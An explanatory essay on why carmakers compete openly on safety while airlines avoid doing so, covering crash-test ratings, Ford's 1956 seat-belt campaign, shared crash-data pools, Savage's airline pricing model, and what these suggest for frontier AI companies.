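# When companies compete on safety and when they agree not to: cars, airlines, medicines and frontier AI

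## What does it mean to compete on safety, or to agree not to?

In some industries that sell risky products, companies advertise that they are safer than their rivals, and cars are the usual example. Airlines are the usual example of an industry where companies almost never mention a competitor's accidents and often share what they know about how accidents happen.

Mazda's web page *There's a New Leader in Safety* is a typical car advertisement. It lists eight Top Safety Pick+ awards for 2026, more than any other brand had won by March of that year. Kelley Blue Book's *Mazda Wins Eight IIHS Top Safety Pick Plus Awards* explains that the awards come from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a private laboratory that car insurers pay for. In July Mazda (2026) raised the count to nine. The company names no competitor, but it compares itself with all of them by claiming more awards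 than any other brand.

Airlines rarely mention how their safety records compare with their rivals', the Northwestern University economist Ian Savage observes in *Competition on the Basis of Safety?*. They talk freely about how much safer flying has become over the decades and how well it compares with travel by land, which reflects equally well on every airline. But Savage writes that people regard it as a little unseemly for one airline to advertise a better crash rate than another's, and that the advertisement might backfire by reminding passengers that aircraft crash. An airline that wants to hint that it is safer uses what he calls code words, such as praise for the experience of its mechanics.

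Mazda's page is an example of open safety competition, in which rivals publicly claim to be safer than one another to win customers. Airlines follow a non-competition safety norm, which is a shared understanding, written or not, that rivals do not use safety against each other. Accounts of the norm's origin differ. Voss (2010), then president of the Flight Safety Foundation, described it in *Gentlemen's Agreement* as an understanding among airlines that had always existed. James Higgins (2025), in *What the AI industry could learn from airlines on safety*, credits a decision by the Commercial Aviation Safety Team, which US industry, labour and government organisations formed in 1997. Both could be right if the group adopted an existing custom.

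### Four kinds of restraint

People who want other industries to copy the airlines do not always say what they mean by "airlines don't compete on safety." The phrase can refer to four practices that are often confused: staying silent about rivals' safety, sharing safety data, setting joint standards, and agreeing to limit or slow a product.

The simplest way for firms to avoid competing on safety is to leave it out of their advertising, which needs no organisation or paperwork. Each firm can still spend as much or as little on safety as it likes. Savage points out that an airline could cut maintenance and training and still charge the normal fare, since passengers would not see the difference and the crashes, if any, might come years later. Rivals that stay silent about safety do nothing to expose the cuts.

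Sharing data takes much more work. US airlines do it through the Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing programme (ASIAS), which gives members joint analyses and industry benchmarks, so each airline can compare itself with the industry as a whole. They also share information in person. *Out Front on Airline Safety*, from the US aviation regulator, the FAA, describes a twice-yearly meeting where operators, unions and manufacturers tell each other about safety problems and what they did about them.

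Carmakers share data this way and still compete. In 2018 a group of them set up a data pool with the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, modelled on ASIAS. For its second study, published in January 2025, nine carmakers with about 80% of the US passenger market supplied data on some 98 million vehicles, according to NHTSA's *Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety*. MITRE, a non-profit that acts as the neutral party, matched those records with police crash reports and found that automatic emergency braking cuts front-to-rear crashes roughly in half. Each carmaker gets back anonymised totals and can compare its own vehicles with the average.

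Mazda is one of the nine, and its head of vehicle safety is the partnership's communications chair, according to MITRE's *Merging Auto Technologies with Crash Data Saves Lives on U.S. Roads*. So the company pools crash data with its competitors while telling customers that it leads them on safety. It can do both because the two activities use different information. MITRE assures members that nobody will use the pooled data for competitive advantage, but any carmaker can advertise the results that IIHS publishes for each model. The carmakers' agreement not to compete covers only the pooled data, not safety in general.

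Joint standards set a minimum level of safety. In aviation, Voss notes, the bolts that hold a wing on follow an engineering society's standard, and an airline has to pass an industry audit before it can join the International Air Transport Association. He wanted many more such standards. Leading airlines went far beyond the legal minimum, he argued, but a competitor that did only the minimum could undercut them on cost and threaten to drive them out of business. He also thought the industry would have to publicly call out airlines that refused to go along. He therefore wanted airlines to set more standards together and to stop keeping quiet about their rivals.

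An agreement to limit or delay a product is a different matter. In a well-known case, the US Justice Department sued the carmakers in January 1969 over pollution-control equipment. According to the history website Pop History Dig, the government alleged that for more than a decade no carmaker would go ahead with a new device unless the others agreed, and that they planned to release such devices only at a time they had agreed on. The companies denied wrongdoing. Chrysler complained that the charges would "inevitably inhibit" joint work on pollution, Time's *Autos Cooperation or Conspiracy* reported. The parties settled after eight months of negotiation, according to the court's opinion, published on vLex as *United States v. Automobile*, so no trial established whether the joint work had been research or collusion.

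The terms of that settlement matter for the other kinds of restraint too. They barred the four big American carmakers and their trade association from sharing confidential information about emission controls, and from presenting a united front to regulators on safety and emission standards, according to Environmental Law Reporter's *United States v. Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Ass'n of the United States* (1981). Because the government suspected these companies of holding a product back, their sharing of technical information looked like part of how they did it, though the same practice looks harmless, even admirable, among airlines.

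A firm can "compete on safety" upwards, by being safer and saying so, or downwards, by cutting safety to get ahead on price or speed. The airline norm that Higgins and Savage describe stops firms from boasting about their safety. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, then at OpenAI, worry about downward competition in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). They say AI companies cooperate when each keeps up an acceptable level of investment in safety on the understanding that the others will do the same, and that companies which do this can still compete as hard as before in research and development. An industry could have an understanding against boasting about safety without one about investing in it, or the reverse.

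### What a buyer can judge

Whether a firm gains by advertising its safety depends on what buyers can check. Economists sort goods by when buyers learn their quality. Buyers can judge a search good, such as a banana, before paying (Geoff Riley, *Trust Me, I'm an Expert*, 2026). They can judge an experience good, such as a haircut, only once they have had it. They cannot reliably judge a credence good even afterwards. Darby and Karni worked out the idea of credence goods in a 1973 paper on fraud (Market Subwiki, *Credence good*). Car repair is an everyday example. If a garage replaces a part it says is worn and the car runs well, the owner never learns whether it would have run just as well with the old part.

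Safety does not fit neatly into this scheme. Savage classes flying as a search good because crashes are public knowledge, and somebody who has never flown can look them up. But he also says that safety is a matter of probability, which no passenger can check on a given trip, and that even professionals struggle to work out a particular airline's chance of a crash. It seems more accurate to treat an airline's accident record as a search good and the underlying risk as closer to a credence good, because a thousand uneventful flights would feel much the same on an airline that was twice as dangerous.

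Safety is observable when a buyer can judge it before buying, directly or through a test or rating the buyer can trust. A good test can make safety observable when it otherwise wouldn't be. For example, a buyer who can't tell by looking at a car how it will behave in a collision can look up how the same model did in a laboratory crash test.

### Four conditions, and a question they leave out

In a simple economic model, companies' silence about safety is surprising. Savage considers two airlines on one route. If both are equally safe, they can compete only on price, and they cut fares until neither makes a profit. If one offers more safety at a higher fare, it attracts cautious passengers, the other attracts thrifty ones, and both make money. Firms should therefore want to differ on safety and to say so. Where they don't, something in the market must be preventing it, and four conditions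 are the main possible causes.

- Buyers may or may not be able to see how safe a product is. If they can, a firm can charge for being safer, which pushes it towards open competition. If they can't, extra safety brings in no extra revenue and an advertisement about it persuades nobody, so the firm has reason to stay quiet.
- Accidents may be frequent and comparable enough to rank firms, or not. A fair ranking divides accidents by exposure, the amount of use against which one counts them, such as flights or vehicle-years. Plentiful accidents in similar conditions make rankings possible and push firms to compete on them. If accidents are very rare, a clean record may be luck, and boasting about it is a gamble.
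- Firms may share suppliers, infrastructure or a common reputation. One firm's accident then has a spillover, a loss or gain that it causes to rivals. When rivals mostly lose, because customers come to distrust the whole industry, each firm has reason to help the others avoid accidents and to avoid drawing attention to them. When rivals mostly gain, because frightened customers switch to them, competition pays.
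- Somebody has to pay for the harm. Under strict liability, a duty to compensate for harm without proof that the firm was careless, each firm bears the cost of its own accidents, which gives it a private reason to be safer and leaves it free to compete. Under pooled liability, such as mutual insurance, firms pay for one another's accidents, and each has a reason to watch over the rest and share what it learns.

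These four expectations concern direction only. They may conflict in any one industry, and the theory does not establish which should prevail.

They also leave out whether the harm falls on the buyer or on somebody else. The reasoning about observable safety assumes that customers pay more for protection because they are the ones at risk. Askell and colleagues give the example of a 2018 recall of more than 8,000 Volkswagens over a brake fault. The fault endangered the people in the cars, but also pedestrians and other drivers, who had no say in the purchase. Economists call this kind of harm a negative externality, and they usually predict that firms will spend too little on preventing it, however well informed their customers are.

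Car safety involves harm both to buyers and to other people. IIHS's *2026 Top Safety Picks* warns shoppers that larger, heavier vehicles generally protect better than small ones. That advice helps the buyer of a heavy vehicle but not the driver of a lighter one that it hits. For 2026, IIHS (2026) also tightened the crash-avoidance requirements for its top award, whose criteria include a good result in preventing collisions with pedestrians. A carmaker that wants to use the award to attract customers now has to protect some people outside its vehicles too. No such award existed in the 1969 pollution case. *Time* put the cost of the new exhaust systems at up to $50 each, which the buyer paid, while everyone who breathed the air benefited. Being first would probably not have won a carmaker many sales, with or without an agreement to wait.

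### Why compare AI companies with these industries

A frontier AI developer is a company that builds general-purpose AI systems at or near the highest current capability, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. These companies commonly publish a system card with a new model, which is their own report on its capabilities, risks and safety tests. Most people who compare them with older industries hope to borrow something that worked there, most often from aviation. The World Economic Forum's *How can the aviation industry make AI safer?* (2022) proposed confidential databases, like those for aviation staff, where AI professionals could raise concerns and users could report problems. Higgins wants an AI counterpart to the Commercial Aviation Safety Team, and a button in every AI product that would report a bad answer to both the company and the shared body. Askell and colleagues compared incentives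 instead. They wrote that in most industries the market, liability law and regulation all give firms reasons to make their products safe. In 2019 they judged all three weaker for AI, partly because customers cannot evaluate a complex model and partly because the harm may fall on people who never bought anything. They also asked why drugmakers, who profit from reaching the market early too, do not race each other to the bottom on safety. They thought the most plausible answer was that an established industry has to bear more of the cost of its own failures.

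## Why do carmakers compete openly on safety?

American carmakers used to advertise styling and horsepower, and they said almost as little about safety as airlines do now. In September 1955, Ford made safety a main theme of the campaign for its 1956 models, but within six months its managers had changed their minds.

### Ford's 1956 campaign

*Seat Belts* (Ronan, 1979), a history for the US Department of Transportation, traces the campaign to crash research at Cornell University. Police and doctors in parts of three states filled in detailed forms for Cornell on every wreck in their area. The forms showed that people thrown from a car had more than twice the risk of a significant injury, at a time when many drivers believed that being thrown out would save them. Ford also did its own study, which compared 81 cars that had seat belts with 81 similar cars that had none and found about 60% less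 injury in the cars with belts.

Every 1956 Ford came with stronger door latches and a steering wheel that collapsed slowly under the driver's weight. Seat belts and a padded dashboard were optional and cost $25 together. Ford raised its advertising budget by 30%, to about $21.8 million, and set aside a third of it for safety. On live television, a crane lifted a Ford by its seat belt. The company also sent dealers brochures that compared pictures of crashed Fords and crashed Chevrolets. Chevrolet was Ford's main rival, whereas Mazda today does not name the competitors it beats on safety.

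General Motors (GM), which made Chevrolets, opposed all of this and had already refused to help pay for Cornell's work. Its safety engineer, Howard Gandelot, chaired a seat-belt committee at the carmakers' trade association, which the government later sued in the smog case. In 1955 the committee concluded that it would be unethical for its engineers to recommend belts, citing an experiment in which researchers strapped drugged dogs into a cage with window-washers' belts and dropped the cage. Ford and Chrysler rejected the report, and the association never published it.

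According to one critic Ronan quotes, GM believed that a carmaker hurt business if it made driving look like "anything but fun". Savage gives a similar reason why an airline's boasts about its crash rate might backfire. GM was worried that talk of accidents would reduce sales for every carmaker, including the one doing the talking.

Chevrolet began to pull away from Ford in late December 1955. In January Ford's top management told its publicity staff to play safety down. New advertisements followed in March, and by late summer they no longer mentioned it. The industry concluded that "safety doesn't sell", and museum visitors can still read that verdict in The Henry Ford's *1956 Ford Ad, "You'll Be Safer in a '56 Ford!"*

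The sales figures don't show that the 1956 safety campaign hurt Ford. Its share of new cars rose from 27.6% in 1955 to 28.4% in 1956, and its factory sales fell by 25.5% while the whole industry's fell by 26.6%. Ford said that one buyer in seven had ordered seat belts, though Ronan also gives a figure of 11.2%, or about one in nine. Safety padding, another 1956 option, went into 45% of Fords, compared with the 4% of buyers who had ordered power steering in its first year. Robert McNamara, who had championed the campaign, told a congressional committee that buckle makers used to supplying 50 a month faced orders for 1,000 a day. Ford and McNamara had reasons to make the campaign look good, and most of their customers still turned the belts down. But probably only 5% to 7% of buyers across the industry took them, so Ford's advertising did sell more belts.

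Ford's executives said they dropped the safety campaign because sales were falling. But sales may have fallen because the 1956 Ford was a weak car. GM had restyled the Chevrolet while Ford had hardly changed its own model, and some Ford officials thought the safety theme had sold about 200,000 more cars than they had expected in a bad year. The consumer campaigner Ralph Nader blamed GM for the campaign's end. He wrote that a GM executive telephoned Ford's head of sales in December 1955 to complain, and that others appealed to former GM men in senior posts at Ford. Ronan repeats this account, citing Nader's book and two doctoral dissertations but no document from either company. It is plausible, given what GM was doing elsewhere, but unproven. One campaign in an unusual sales year cannot show which explanation is right, and it was poor evidence for a lesson that the industry repeated for years.

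Ronan concludes that Ford's retreat delayed seat belts by ten years and led to 200,000 deaths. His figure relies on Ford's estimate that belts in every car would have halved road deaths. That would have required nearly everybody to wear them, but when Nash, a smaller carmaker, fitted belts to 40,000 cars in 1949, it found a year later that people had used only 1,000 of them.

The campaign also had a weakness that more advertising could not have fixed, because customers had to take Ford's word on whether a Ford was safer than a Chevrolet. In 1956 Consumers Union, a product-testing organisation, bought and tested 39 brands of seat belt. Two-thirds failed, including belts that Chevrolet and Pontiac offered as options. Shoppers could not have told the good belts from the bad ones by looking, and the trade association had helped to block a common standard. Ford claimed that its safety package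 would cut crash injuries by 35% to 50%, but it had calculated that figure itself.

### Crash tests that anyone can compare

Federal safety standards took effect in 1968 and set a minimum for every car. NHTSA began its New Car Assessment Program (NCAP) in 1978, with a test that simulated a head-on collision between two identical cars. According to a trade article in WardsAuto from about 2000, the NCAP crash is similar to the compliance crash that every car has to pass before it can go on sale, but it is faster and no car has to pass it. Its only purpose is to inform shoppers, through a rating of one to five stars.

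IIHS, the insurers' laboratory, started its own ratings in 1995. Its first test simulated a 40 mph crash between two similar vehicles overlapping by 40% of their width. Each car gets one of four grades, which are good, acceptable, marginal and poor. IIHS added a side test in 2003, a roof test in 2009, a harsher front test with only 25% overlap in 2012, and the same front test on the passenger's side in 2017 (Schumacher, Teoh and Nolan, 2026, *Lives saved through the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's crashworthiness ratings program*).

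*Are Coarse Ratings Fine?* (Liu, Ranjan and Shiller, 2020) describes how IIHS turns crash measurements into a grade. In the side test, a 1,500 kg barrier hits a parked car at 50 km/h. Engineers measure how far the pillar between the doors moves towards the driver's seat, and how the crash affects the dummy's head, neck, torso, and pelvis and thighs. Each body region gets the grade of its worst measurement. A demerit system then combines the results for the four regions and the car's structure into one overall grade. The raw measurements are in technical reports that few shoppers would read.

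Published crash tests made car safety observable in a way that Ford's brochures could not. Every model hits the same barrier at the same speed, so the results don't depend on how carefully its owners drive, as driver death rates do. The testers don't sell cars, and shoppers can see the results before many people have died in the model.

Carmakers learn to pass safety tests, so a test whose criteria never changed would soon stop distinguishing between models. IIHS dropped the roof test in 2022, when virtually every vehicle was getting a good grade. Kelley Blue Book's *45 Vehicles Win Top IIHS Safety Award* points out that IIHS can change its criteria more easily than NHTSA, which must go through a long policy process and let the industry comment. When IIHS demanded better protection for back-seat passengers in 2025, the number of award-winning models fell to 48, from 71 at the same point in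 2024, according to *IIHS Top Safety Pick Winners Protect Back Seat Riders in 2025* (2025). A year later the rules were tougher again, yet IIHS counted 63 winners. Hyundai responded to the tougher rules by changing the rear seat-belt buckles on its Palisade. IIHS notes that only Palisades built after November 2025 qualify for the top award, and earlier ones get no award.

The best comparison with 1956 is Ford's own experience in the late 1990s, when it again had a vehicle with an obvious weakness. Its Windstar minivan lacked the second sliding door that competitors had. Ford again advertised safety, but this time it could point to a five-star government rating. WardsAuto reports that the Windstar gained market share. Toyota soon ran advertisements with pictures of its own smashed minivan, and DaimlerChrysler engineers made last-minute changes to their next minivan to raise its side-crash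 rating from three stars to four.

The other carmakers came under pressure to advertise safety too. Sue Cischke, a senior DaimlerChrysler executive, disliked the star ratings but told the magazine that competitors' advertising "makes our quietness kind of sound like 'Don't you guys have anything to say?'" GM had put side airbags in a minivan in 1998, before any competitor, and its director of engineering said he was embarrassed that the company had failed to advertise them. In 1955 GM had wanted nobody to talk about crashes. The star ratings don't explain all of this change, because buyers had also come to care more about safety. DaimlerChrysler's market research found that 64% of buyers called safety features extremely important in 1981, and 84% in 1999.

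### Do the ratings sell cars?

Award-winning cars may sell well because they are better cars in general, not because of the award. *Do Weight-Neutral Safety Ratings Curb the Vehicle Arms Race?* (Duong and Scott, 2025) separates the two explanations by using yearly changes in IIHS's rules. In 2017, for example, a car could win a Top Safety Pick regardless of its headlights, but in 2018 its headlights needed at least an acceptable grade. Two cars with the same test results could therefore differ in whether they had the award, depending on the year. The study uses new-vehicle registrations in Texas for 2014–2019, covering about 5.3 million sales. To isolate the award's effect, it holds constant each car's result on each of eight tests, its model, and the popularity of its brand in each city and year.

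The award raised demand for a model by an estimated 11%. For a typical model with 0.6% of the market, that means a rise to roughly 0.66%. The estimate is imprecise, and the standard error allows for anything from almost no effect to about 22%. It also includes the effect of advertising by carmakers and dealers after a model wins. This combined effect is useful for judging whether open safety competition pays, because a carmaker deciding whether to pursue an award cares about both together.

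IIHS has looked for the effect more directly by telephoning dealers. *Effects of Small Overlap Frontal Crash Test Results on Vehicle Sales* (Cicchino, 2013) reports interviews with 275 Subaru dealers and 275 Jeep dealers after the institute published small SUVs' results in its harsher front-crash test. The Subaru Forester did best, and the Jeep Patriot received the lowest grade. Among the dealers who gave figures, Forester sales rose 14%, from 1,243 in the week before the announcement to 1,422 in the week after. Patriot sales went from 426 to 419. An earlier survey found a 41% rise in sales of the Volvo S60, another top performer.

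These data are weak. They cover only one week before and one week after, the second week ran into a holiday weekend when many dealers hold sales, and the institute was measuring the influence of its own ratings. Sales of all Subarus rose by 11% too, so the Forester's extra gain was small. Only 38% of Jeep dealers had heard about the poor grade, and 5% said that a customer had second thoughts because of the tests. Good ratings may become better known because the winning carmaker pays to publicize them, while nobody does this for poor ratings. Carmakers are far more willing to advertise their own good ratings than to point out a rival's poor one.

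### Do they save lives?

Schumacher and colleagues, who work for IIHS, estimate that better results in its tests saved 48,352 lives between 1999 and 2024. They first compare deaths per registered vehicle in cars with a good grade and cars with a lower one. If good cars have 20% fewer deaths, the effectiveness, E, is 0.2. They then ask how many people would have died if the share of good cars on the road had stayed at its starting level. With F actual deaths in a year, a starting share G₀ and a current share G, the formula is:

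Lives saved = F × E × (G − G₀) / (1 − E × G)

If 1,000 people die in a year, good cars have 20% fewer deaths, and their share of the fleet has grown from 25% to 75%, the formula gives 1,000 × 0.2 × 0.5 / 0.85, or about 118 lives saved. The researchers did this for each test and each year, separately for people with and without seat belts, and added up the results. The original front test accounts for 24,920 of the lives saved, the side test for 18,224, and the 2017 passenger-side test for 185.

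The total assumes that the ratings caused the whole rise in the share of good cars. Some carmakers would surely have improved their cars anyway, because of federal standards, NCAP or engineering progress. The researchers tried to limit this overcounting by including only cars with certain equipment, such as frontal airbags, and they argue that each IIHS test came at a time when the government's tests were unlikely to explain the change. NHTSA was more cautious in a 2024 report on lives saved by vehicle technology, crediting no lives to any testing programme apart from the first few years of NCAP, because it had already counted the improvements under other headings.

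There are other reasons to treat the total as rough. The calculation doesn't adjust for drivers' age or sex, or for vehicle weight. The paper is also a preprint from the organisation that runs the ratings, and it estimates that insurers' $600 million in funding has returned nearly 900 times as much to society. But some errors make the total too low, since the count leaves out cars that IIHS never tested and deaths where nobody recorded whether the victim wore a belt. Tens of thousands of lives saved seems believable, but 48,352 is much more exact than the method allows.

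There is stronger evidence that the grades track real danger, at least between the top and bottom grades. Schumacher and colleagues cite a 2011 study in which drivers of cars with a good side grade had a 70% lower risk of dying in a side crash than drivers of cars with a poor one. For the harsher front test, the difference was only 12%.

Duong and Scott also estimated how much safer award winners are, using 544,340 vehicles in two-car crashes in Texas. They report that the award cuts the chance of a death by 160%, which is impossible because a risk cannot fall by more than 100%. The error looks like a misplaced decimal point. They give the fall as 0.18 percentage points against a baseline of 0.11%, but their table and a later part of the paper use 0.018 points. That would be a fall of about 16%, which is plausible but barely distinguishable from zero given the margin of error. This is a working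 paper, and its safety figure is not reliable enough to quote until it is corrected.

### What the grades leave out

A carmaker that wants a high grade has reason to improve what the test measures and little reason to improve anything else. In IIHS's first frontal test, 40% of the car's front took the impact. Once nearly all cars did well, the institute studied the deaths that still occurred in them. Cicchino cites a finding that nearly a quarter of the serious frontal crashes involved a narrower strip at the corner. This led IIHS to add a test of that strip on the driver's side in 2012. In 2017 it added a passenger-side test to make sure that carmakers strengthened both sides. Back-seat protection lagged behind front-seat protection until the institute put a dummy in the back too.

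Emily Thomas of Consumer Reports says, "When tests get tougher, cars get safer." That seems right, but it means that the testers decide which dangers carmakers work on, and that some dangers go unaddressed for years. Occasionally, a change that raises a car's score may even make it less safe for some passengers. GM's director of engineering told WardsAuto that a more forceful side airbag could earn a fifth star but might endanger a child sitting in the wrong position, and that GM would rather lose the star.

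Most cars also get four or five stars from NHTSA, and fewer than three is rare, Liu and colleagues note. A carmaker that has reached the top grade can't earn a better one by making its car safer. In theory, coarse grades can also help, because a carmaker just below a threshold has a strong reason to improve enough to cross it, and a finer scale would weaken that incentive. To compare these effects, Liu and colleagues built a continuous safety score from crash measurements and death rates, and simulated which cars Americans would have bought if they had seen it. In the simulation, deaths fell by 7.4%, or about 1,850 a year. This assumes the cars themselves stay the same, so the gain would shrink if carmakers responded by spending less on safety. Liu and colleagues think the response would have to be large to cancel the gain.

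The most serious gap in crash ratings is that they don't measure the danger a vehicle poses to people in the other car. A front-crash test into a fixed barrier imitates a collision with a vehicle of the same weight, so the result doesn't reflect the advantage a heavy vehicle has over a lighter one. NHTSA tells shoppers to compare its overall scores only between vehicles of the same class and within 250 pounds of each other. In 2015 the 2,400-pound Chevrolet Spark won a Top Safety Pick and the 5,900-pound Ford Expedition EL did not, but the Spark's driver would be in more danger if the two collided.

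Duong and Scott estimate that every extra 1,000 pounds in the opposing vehicle raises the chance of a death in the lighter car by 0.034 percentage points, or 31% of the baseline. Earlier work they cite put the increase at 47%. Buyers who know this have a reason to choose a car heavier than the average, which raises the average and gives the next buyer the same reason.

Safety ratings that counted weight would be more accurate for the buyer. But Duong and Scott calculate that they would also make an extra 1,000 pounds about 20% more attractive, and that the resulting difference between new and old vehicles would cost other road users about $213 million a year in deaths. Their calculation combines several uncertain estimates, and the 20% is not statistically distinguishable from zero. The direction of the argument is still persuasive, and leaving weight out of the ratings may protect the public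 better even though it gives shoppers less information.

Competition on ratings has worked best where the customer is the person at risk. Leaving weight out of the ratings doesn't penalize carmakers for making heavy vehicles. IIHS designed the 2003 side test around a barrier that imitates an SUV or pickup, so the maker of a small car has to protect its customers from large vehicles, but the maker of a large vehicle gets no lower grade for the damage that vehicle does to other cars.

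### Sharing crash data with competitors

In 1955 Ford offered Cornell a large donation for a study of seat belts, door latches and padding. The project's director turned it down because money from a single company might make the results look biased. He and Ford's safety engineer then sought support from the whole industry. Chrysler matched Ford's contribution, but GM refused even after the director appealed to its president.

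Most of the carmakers below advertise their crash-test results against each other, but they also research safety together. In 2018 carmakers and NHTSA set up a data pool called the Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety (PARTS). PARTS's *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025) lists a GM employee and an NHTSA official as joint heads of the group that worked on its methods. Ford, Honda, Hyundai, Kia, Mazda, Mitsubishi, Stellantis and Subaru also contributed staff. A Toyota engineer co-chairs the governing board, according to MITRE.

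As with Mazda, the pool and the advertisements draw on different information. The pool's braking study, MITRE's *A Study on Real-world Effectiveness*, used 21.2 million police-reported crashes, which a single carmaker would struggle to match. When such a study finds that a technology works, every company that sells it benefits, and none learns anything it could advertise against the others.

MITRE's *PARTS partnering to advance traffic safety* (2025) describes NHTSA and the carmakers as peers with an equal voice in what to study. Under the partnership's rules, the Department of Transportation, NHTSA's parent, sees only the combined results, not a carmaker's own data or how it compares with the others. NHTSA, which issues the star safety ratings, therefore cannot use the data a company shares to grade its cars.

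## Why do airlines not claim to be safer than their rivals?

US carmakers pool crash data and still advertise their safety against each other. Airlines also pool safety data, but they don't advertise against each other on safety. According to IATA's *Safety Leadership in Practice* (2026), one of the messages Delta Air Lines shows its employees online and in break rooms begins "We don't compete on safety" and says that Delta shares good practice and data with the whole industry.

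### How far the norm reaches

The gentlemen's agreement Voss described was only that airlines would not criticize each other's safety efforts. Savage observed a broader practice, in which airlines generally said nothing about their rivals' safety records.

Pilots' unions, which often criticise airlines, also mostly avoid claiming that one airline is safer than another. In April 2024, when United Airlines was under public and government scrutiny, the union for American Airlines' pilots wrote to its members that American could just as easily have been in United's place. It then listed problems at American, including tools left in wheel wells (Skift, 2024). After the safety incidents of early 2025, the president of the Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA), the largest pilots' union, credited the two trained pilots on every flight deck with keeping air travel the safest form of transport (ALPA,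 2025). He did not compare airlines with one another.

An accident at one airline can make another airline's safety claim offensive. The in-flight magazine of AirAsia, a Malaysian low-cost airline, assured passengers that their plane would "never get lost" thanks to the pilots' training. On 8 March 2014, a Malaysia Airlines plane carrying 239 people disappeared. AirAsia's chairman said the magazine had been printed before then, but he withdrew it and expressed "deep regret and remorse", according to Fox News and The Star's *AirAsia clarifies magazine article* (2014). The magazine article hadn't mentioned a competitor, and AirAsia could neither predict nor control the accident.

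The norm may be weakening. In View from the Wing's *United Airlines CEO Breaks Century Old Taboo, Questions Future Of Safety*, the travel blogger Gary Leff says he has heard of airline sales teams raising doubts about competitors' safety. He suspects that staff turnover during the pandemic brought in people who never learned the custom. His evidence about sales teams is hearsay, and the breach in his headline is mild. United's chief executive had argued against a rule making airlines pay passengers for delays, saying it would tempt airlines to fly when they shouldn't. That argument applied to United as much as to its rivals.

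### Why airlines should want to differ

Savage's model of two airlines, in which both profit by differing in safety, starts from what a single traveller gains. Suppose both offer the same schedule and comfort, and one is safer and more expensive. A traveller's gain from flying is

U = v − θ(1 − S) − p

where v is the value of the trip apart from safety, p is the fare, and S is the probability that the flight does not crash, so 1 − S is the risk of a crash. The letter θ (theta) stands for how much this traveller minds being in a crash, measured in money. Savage allows θ to differ from person to person.

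Call the safer airline H and the other L. A traveller is indifferent between them when the gain from each is the same, which happens when

θ = (p_H − p_L) / (S_H − S_L)

Travellers choose the safer airline over a cheaper one if avoiding a crash is worth more to them than the difference in fares divided by the difference in crash risk. Those for whom it is worth less choose the cheaper airline.

What the airlines should do depends on what they are free to choose. If the government sets a single fare for both, each airline moves its safety level towards the middle of travellers' tastes to win customers from the other, until the two are identical. If they can set their own fares but have the same safety level, a price war wipes out their profits. If they choose their safety levels first and their fares afterwards, the fares settle at

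p_H = [2c_H + c_L + (2θ_max − θ_min)(S_H − S_L)] / 3

p_L = [c_H + 2c_L + (θ_max − 2θ_min)(S_H − S_L)] / 3

Here c_H and c_L are the two airlines' costs per passenger, and θ_max and θ_min are the values for the most and least cautious travellers. The last term in each formula grows with the safety gap, so both airlines earn more per passenger when the gap is wider. Cautious travellers won't leave the safer airline for a small discount, so it doesn't have to match its rival's fares. The cheaper airline can then raise its own fares a little.

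US deregulation offers a rough test of the model. Until 1978 a federal board controlled fares and routes. Borenstein and Rose (2014) explain in *How Airline Markets Work…or Do They?* that the Airline Deregulation Act ended that control but left the FAA's safety rules in place. The model suggests that American airlines should have come to differ more in safety after 1978, and should have begun to say so. But Savage reports that the safety records of most mainstream American airlines are still statistically indistinguishable.

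### What a safer flight is worth

An illustrative calculation suggests one reason, which is that the safety gap between two airlines is worth very little to a single passenger. Suppose the chance of dying on a flight is 1 in 5 million on one airline and 1 in 10 million on the other, and that a traveller would pay at the rate of $10 million for a life. The difference in risk is 1 in 10 million, so the safer flight is worth

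$10,000,000 × 1/10,000,000 = $1

Now suppose the same person is choosing between two cars, and the safer one cuts the risk of death by 20 per million vehicle-years. Over ten years of ownership this adds up to 200 in a million, which is worth

$10,000,000 × 200/1,000,000 = $2,000

A traveller would have to take 2,000 flights on the safer airline to get as much benefit as a car buyer gets from choosing the safer car. The car buyer also makes the decision once, and can spend an afternoon reading crash-test results for $2,000 worth of safety. A traveller gains only $1 worth of safety per flight, which isn't worth ten minutes of research.

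The real risks in rich countries are much lower than in this example. In 2010 the risk of being killed on a flight with a US airline was about 1 in 113 million, according to FlightGlobal. If a life is valued at $10 million, halving that risk is worth about four cents per flight to each passenger.

But many people fear flying far more than these sums imply. Savage cites a 1978 survey of 30 common risks in which commercial aviation scored highest for dread, well above handguns and motorcycles, because people felt that a crash would certainly kill them and that they could do nothing to save themselves. Someone who minds a plane crash ten times as much as the example assumes would pay $10 for the safer flight.

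An advertisement claiming better safety might let an airline charge more, but it might also remind people of crashes and put some of them off flying. An airline of Delta's size has about 5,000 departures a day. With 150 passengers on each, an extra dollar per passenger would bring in about $270 million a year. At an average fare of $200, the airline would lose the same amount if just one customer in 200 decided not to fly.

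### Savage's six conditions

The model makes several assumptions, and Savage goes through six that would have to hold before airlines differed in safety.

In the model, a safer airline and a cheaper one can both stay on a route only if the most cautious traveller minds a crash at least about twice as much as the least cautious one. Otherwise, the cheaper airline loses money and leaves. Savage knows of no study that measured this variation among airline passengers, but he expects it exists because some people cycle without helmets or put off replacing worn tyres, and others don't.

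Travellers also have to know how safe each airline is, and he thinks this is where the market fails most clearly. Crashes at any one airline are so rare that travellers can learn little about its safety from recent news, and the causes are often so bizarre that nobody can tell whether to blame the airline or bad luck. Figures on engine shutdowns or pilot errors are hard to get and hard to interpret. Some travellers may hope to judge an airline's safety by its service, but the evidence is mixed. One study of nine major US airlines in the 1990s found no link between service complaints and safety incidents, but the same researchers did find a link among 21 regional airlines.

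Even well-informed people may not act on what they know. Some tell themselves that they won't be in a crash, and Savage suggests that such passengers will ignore a safer airline's lower risk but notice its higher fare. This can be true despite the survey on dread, because people can be terrified of crashes in general and still not think about the difference between two airlines.

An airline will also compete on safety only if that is at least as attractive as competing on something else. One that wants to stand out will usually do better with departure times, legroom and frequent-flier schemes, which passengers can compare in a few seconds.

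The fifth condition is that airlines know how to produce a given level of safety. According to the psychologist James Reason, whose work Savage draws on, most accidents in complex systems come from a chain of failures. He compares each defence against accidents to a slice of Swiss cheese, and an accident happens when the holes in all the slices line up. An airline can decide how many defences to have, but it can't be sure how much safer each one makes it. So an airline that advertised a lower risk of crashing would be promising something it couldn't measure.

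Airlines can compete on safety only if minimum standards leave them room to differ. Rules that ban the least safe options make airlines more similar in safety, and some passengers end up paying for more safety than they would have chosen.

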